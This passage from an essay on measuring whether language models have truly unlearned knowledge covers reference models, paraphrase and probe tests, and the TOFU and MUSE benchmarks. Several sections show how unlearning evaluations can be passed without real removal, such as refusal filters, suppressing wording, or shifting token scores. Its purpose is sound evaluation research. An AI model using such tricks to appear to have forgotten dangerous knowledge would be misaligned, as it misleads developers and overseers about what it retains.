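(53 − 31) / (60 − 31) ≈ 0.76

General skill and practice with the form of the questions would help the reference model too, so the subtraction removes most of their effect. If the reference model had also reached 53 per cent, the recovery would not be evidence that the knowledge had survived. The same comparison works for relearning speed if the time the reference model needs to learn the facts replaces the original learning time in Ebbinghaus's formula.

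For invented birthdays, developers can use the model from before it learned them as the reference model, with no extra training. For knowledge from original training, they need to train a new model without the relevant documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their filtered models. If facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove than those learned in original training, the birthday comparison is a poor substitute for one that uses a newly trained model.

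The reference model matters most when the developer wants to remove an abstraction. A developer can divide dates and birthdays into independent groups, but Deeb and Roger acknowledge that this is hard for a skill such as programming. Retraining on some programs teaches methods that also help with others, so improvement on new programs may be ordinary generalization. To tell how much of the skill the retraining taught and how much was already there, the developer has to compare the model with a reference model given the same retraining.

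## What would show that removal worked?

A developer who tests an unlearned model only on the examples in the forget set learns very little. The model may fail because the knowledge is gone, because the method suppressed one wording of it, or because the method damaged the model's knowledge of the whole subject. Developers can borrow an approach from psychologists, who had a similar problem with people who had learned a category and tested them on studied patterns, new patterns at various distances from the prototype, and the prototype itself.

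### Six kinds of question

Suppose a model has trained on 500 articles about a plant virus, and its developer puts 50 of them in the forget set. The developer can give the model the opening of one of those 50 and see whether it continues the text word for word, ask about the article's facts in different words, or ask about articles on the virus outside the forget set.

Other questions concern facts that no article states. If each article reports one outbreak and that week's weather, the pattern that the virus spreads in wet summers appears only across the whole collection. This pattern corresponds to the unseen prototype. Other unstated facts can be deduced. If only aphids carry the virus and a certain island has no aphids, the virus can't spread there. Finally, questions about other plant diseases test whether removal has damaged related, harmless knowledge.

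| Question about | Score after untraining | Score after concept unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| A listed article, word for word | Falls, unless other articles contain the same text | Falls |
| The same facts, reworded | Falls only for facts that no other article contains | Falls |
| Unlisted articles on the virus | Hardly changes | Falls |
| A pattern that no article states | Hardly changes | Falls |
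| A fact that follows from others | Falls only if the deduction needs a fact found only in listed articles | Falls |
| Other plant diseases | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

A score should fall to the reference model's score and no lower. The reference model is trained without the 50 listed articles for untraining, and without all 500 for concept unlearning. The middle column assumes that the listed articles are typical. If they include the only account of a rare strain, scores on unlisted questions about that strain should fall too.

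The results can also suggest how the model stored the articles. In the earlier eight-card example, deleting a card lowered accuracy on that card much more in the exemplar model than in the prototype model, and hardly changed either model's accuracy on the unseen prototype. A large drop in accuracy on the listed articles, with almost none on the wet-summer pattern, therefore suggests that the model had separate records and lost some of them. Small drops everywhere suggest that the listed articles mostly contributed to an abstraction that the other 450 still support. Untraining could have succeeded in either case, but concept unlearning would have failed in both.

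If the model loses the wet-summer pattern but can still recite the articles, the method has damaged an abstraction and left the records from which someone could infer it again. If the model can't recite the articles but still answers reworded questions, it may have learned the facts from the other 450 articles, or the method may have suppressed only the articles' wording. The developer needs the reference model to distinguish between these explanations.

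Testing only the forget set can make a method look better than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) gives an example of models handling both images and text that were less accurate on the forget set than on new examples of the same concepts. The paper makes an exception for exact strings such as credit card numbers, which have no wider concept to test.

### Ruling out other explanations

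The developer should first check that the original model could answer the questions. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends this check because many forget sets now consist of text written by another language model, which may describe things the original model never learned.

For each kind of question, the developer can then calculate

excess = unlearned model's score − reference model's score

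A positive excess suggests knowledge remains, while a negative one means the model does worse than if it had never seen the material, a sign of suppression or damage. Yoon, Jun and No point out that the most common measure of successful unlearning in language models is failure to answer, often with no comparison to a retrained model. This measure favours methods that simply block answers.

A reference model helps only if the questions are varied enough. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small language models. For each model, they trained a reference model on the same data without the facts to be removed. Some unlearned models came close to their reference on the wordings used in training. But on new wordings of the same facts, their loss was on average 2.82 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) below the level for facts never learned,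 which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. Yang and Yeung also retrained the reference models and found that the scores of nine facts in ten moved by at most 0.93 nats. A gap smaller than 0.93 nats between an unlearned model and its reference may therefore be due to chance.

A test-taker can also learn the answers from the test itself. In the amnesia research, Palmeri and Flanery found that people who had seen no training patterns still classified quite well. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using a language model released before the test's fictional authors were invented. After they fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, it did significantly better on questions about others. It can't have remembered the authors, so the questions must have contained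 patterns that helped it guess.

A long prompt can also supply answers. Some researchers search for a 100-token string that makes an unlearned model answer again. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, while specifying 55 per cent of the answers to 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430. That many answers could fit in the prompt, but this doesn't show that they are there. In a more direct test, they optimized a prompt on a model that had memorized the test questions, then gave that prompt to the original model. Accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The prompt may have supplied answers, or it may have just made the model better at multiple-choice questions.

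Scores also need a guessing baseline. If a model either knows an answer or guesses,

share known = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With one such prompt, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9 per cent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions when the model chose a letter, but 26.3 per cent when it answered in its own words. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a model can rarely guess an open answer. If guessing a letter scores 25 per cent, the model knew about 39 per cent of the answers, which is more than the open test showed. But always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent, and with that baseline the share is only about 15 per cent, which is less than the open test showed.

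### How TOFU and MUSE measure up

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used benchmark of invented facts, tests whether a model can forget some of 200 fictional authors. It fine-tunes a model on the answers to 20 questions about each author, then applies an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. It compares the result with a reference model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

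To avoid rewarding the suppression of one wording, the benchmark uses a paraphrased answer. For each question, it calculates

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the paraphrased correct answer

where each probability is adjusted for the answer's length. A statistical test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference model. The p-value of this test is the method's "forget quality", and a high value means that the test found no clear difference. The four original methods did badly. Even with only two authors to remove, none reached the usual threshold of 0.05. By June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported 0.99 in the same setting.

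A high p-value is weak evidence when there are few questions. Two authors supply only 40 questions, and with that many, the test reliably detects a difference between the two models only if the proportion of questions below some truth ratio differs by about 30 percentage points. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the threshold is about 10 points.

TOFU also tests knowledge at three distances from the forget set: the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. In one run, performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts. But TOFU doesn't separate untraining from concept unlearning, because it has no unlisted examples or hidden pattern to test. The forget set includes every training example about each author it covers, so both tasks have the same reference model.

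*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the distinction between exemplars and abstractions because it separately measures whether a model can continue a removed text and whether it can answer questions about the facts in it. The table shows results for news articles, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct text.

| Model | Removed text, word for word | Facts in removed text | Facts to be kept |
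|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on kept articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

The retrained model scores well above zero on articles it never saw, because it can guess some of the words. A developer aiming for zero would prefer gradient ascent, which also destroyed everything the model was meant to keep. NPO suppressed the wording but left most of the facts, scoring 19.6 points below the retrained model on the text and 21.5 points above it on the facts. It would therefore pass a test that measured only whether the model could recite the articles.

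MUSE also tests whether an outsider could tell that the removed articles had been in the training data. A score of 0 matches the retrained model. NPO scored 105.8 because its loss on the removed articles was so high that they stood out. *GROM* (2026) reports −3.80 for a newer method, so the problem can be largely fixed. But the test only suits untraining. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model could pass it for every listed example and still retain knowledge of the topic from other examples.

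In practice, researchers often use benchmarks less carefully than their designers intended. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, looked at 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82 per cent evaluated unlearning with one set of questions to forget and another to retain. They showed how easily a developer can pass such a test on TOFU. A filter that replaced any answer with a refusal when a listed author's full name appeared blocked at least 99.7 per cent of the questions to forget and none of the others, without changing a single weight. (It would fail TOFU's comparison with the reference model, which doesn't refuse.)

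Their other tests mixed removed and retained material. When one prompt asked about both a removed author and a retained one, a model trained to decline questions about removed authors refused both questions, and a method that classifies prompts let both through. A model retrained without the removed author would answer only the question about the retained author correctly. They also replaced one wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2". This generally made the questions easier for the original model, but accuracy after RMU dropped by 28 per cent, to near chance. The usual questions about neighbouring knowledge had not revealed this damage because they rarely mentioned the removed topic.

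Some newer benchmarks address these gaps. According to the survey that recommends checking the original model's knowledge, DUSK uses overlapping documents to distinguish information found only in the forget set from information that also appears in other documents, and KnowUnDo tests whether a method removes too much.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for remaining knowledge in a model's internal activity. They train a probe, a small extra network, to read a particular piece of information from that activity. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) proves that blocking one category at the output of an image classifier reduces accuracy on that category to zero, while every probe of the earlier layers works exactly as before.

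Probes also need a reference model. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used several methods to remove one of ten categories from an image classifier, then trained a probe on labelled images from all ten.

| Model | Accuracy of its own output on the removed category | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Retrained without the category | 0.0% | 45.1% |
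| SCRUB | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0.0% | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 83.4% |

The retrained model had never seen the category, so its probe accuracy of 45 per cent can't reflect surviving knowledge, even though guessing would give only 10 per cent. The probe learned to recognize the category from the labelled images, using features the model had developed for the other nine. The results for SSD and POUR-P are better evidence that something remained. SCRUB matched the retrained model here but differed from it on other internal measures, so one probe isn't enough to show that a method worked.

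In language models, a probe can produce whole answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained probes on some of the questions targeted for removal and tested them on the rest. In one example, where the correct answer was the year 2005, the model answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO, but a probe three layers before the end still produced 2005.

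One objection is that a model may contain readable information without using it. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that this is possible. A language model's last step turns its internal activity into a score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities. If a change in the activity adds the same amount λ to every score, the probabilities stay the same:

exp(vᵢ + λ) / Σ exp(vⱼ + λ) = exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ)

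Information stored along such a direction has no effect on the answer, yet a probe can read it.

Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activity that the probe reads and seeing whether the answers change. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), changing activity along the direction the probe had found suppressed much more recall than changing all the activity at that point, for the same loss of general ability. This suggests that the model did use the information.

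The importance of unused information depends on who can access it. People who can only send questions to the model may never extract it. Anyone who has the weights can train a probe, so in an open-weight model, information that a probe can read is a risk even if the model doesn't use it.

### What a failed search leaves open

A test with good controls shows that removal has failed if it finds the removed knowledge, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that removal worked. Suppose a model fails all 300 questions drawn at random from a large set that can't be answered by guessing. We can then be 95 per cent confident that it could answer no more than about 1 per cent of the whole set. For a dangerous topic, that 1 per cent might include the step that matters most. The result also doesn't cover other kinds of question, or relearning tests that could bring the knowledge back.

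A developer who knows the test can also defeat it. Yang and Yeung built a test that rejected all 45 models that still had the facts and accepted 44 of the 45 reference models. They then took models that still had the facts and subtracted 10 from the scores of the tokens in the removed answers. The altered models passed their full set of output tests in 12 of 45 cases.

### Substitutes for a reference model

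Most of these controls need a reference model, and the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining a modern language model to get one as computationally infeasible. TOFU and MUSE avoid full retraining by adding the material during fine-tuning, but material added that way may be easier to remove. Models trained on filtered data are better references for dangerous knowledge, but someone has to train them from scratch.

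A cheaper control is to compare the removed facts with similar facts that the model never learned. Yang and Yeung did this by ranking the model's scores on both. The number of control facts is important. With m removed facts and n control facts, the smallest p-value this test can give is

1 / (number of ways to choose m items from m + n)

With four of each, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 unlearned models at a time, so a model needed a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to fail. This meant that no model could fail, however much it had retained. With 16 control facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002, and 498 of 820 unlearned models failed. Control facts require no extra training, so there is little reason to use only four. Passing is still weak evidence of removal, since only 28 per cent of the models that passed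 were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent.

Developers can also train pairs of smaller models, one with the material and one without. Yang and Yeung's models had between 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to make 45 such comparisons practical. Small pairs help developers choose a removal method and find bad test questions. A question can't test removal if a small model that never saw the material can answer it.

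A small reference model, trained without the material, is a less reliable guide to how a large model would score without it, because the large model can probably infer more from the rest of its training data. If an unlearned large model beats the small reference, it may have retained the material or may be inferring the answers from other data. If it does no better, that is more reassuring, provided it can still answer questions on neighbouring topics. Researchers could train pairs of models at several sizes to measure how fast the reference score rises with size, but extending that trend to a model hundreds of times larger would still be a guess.
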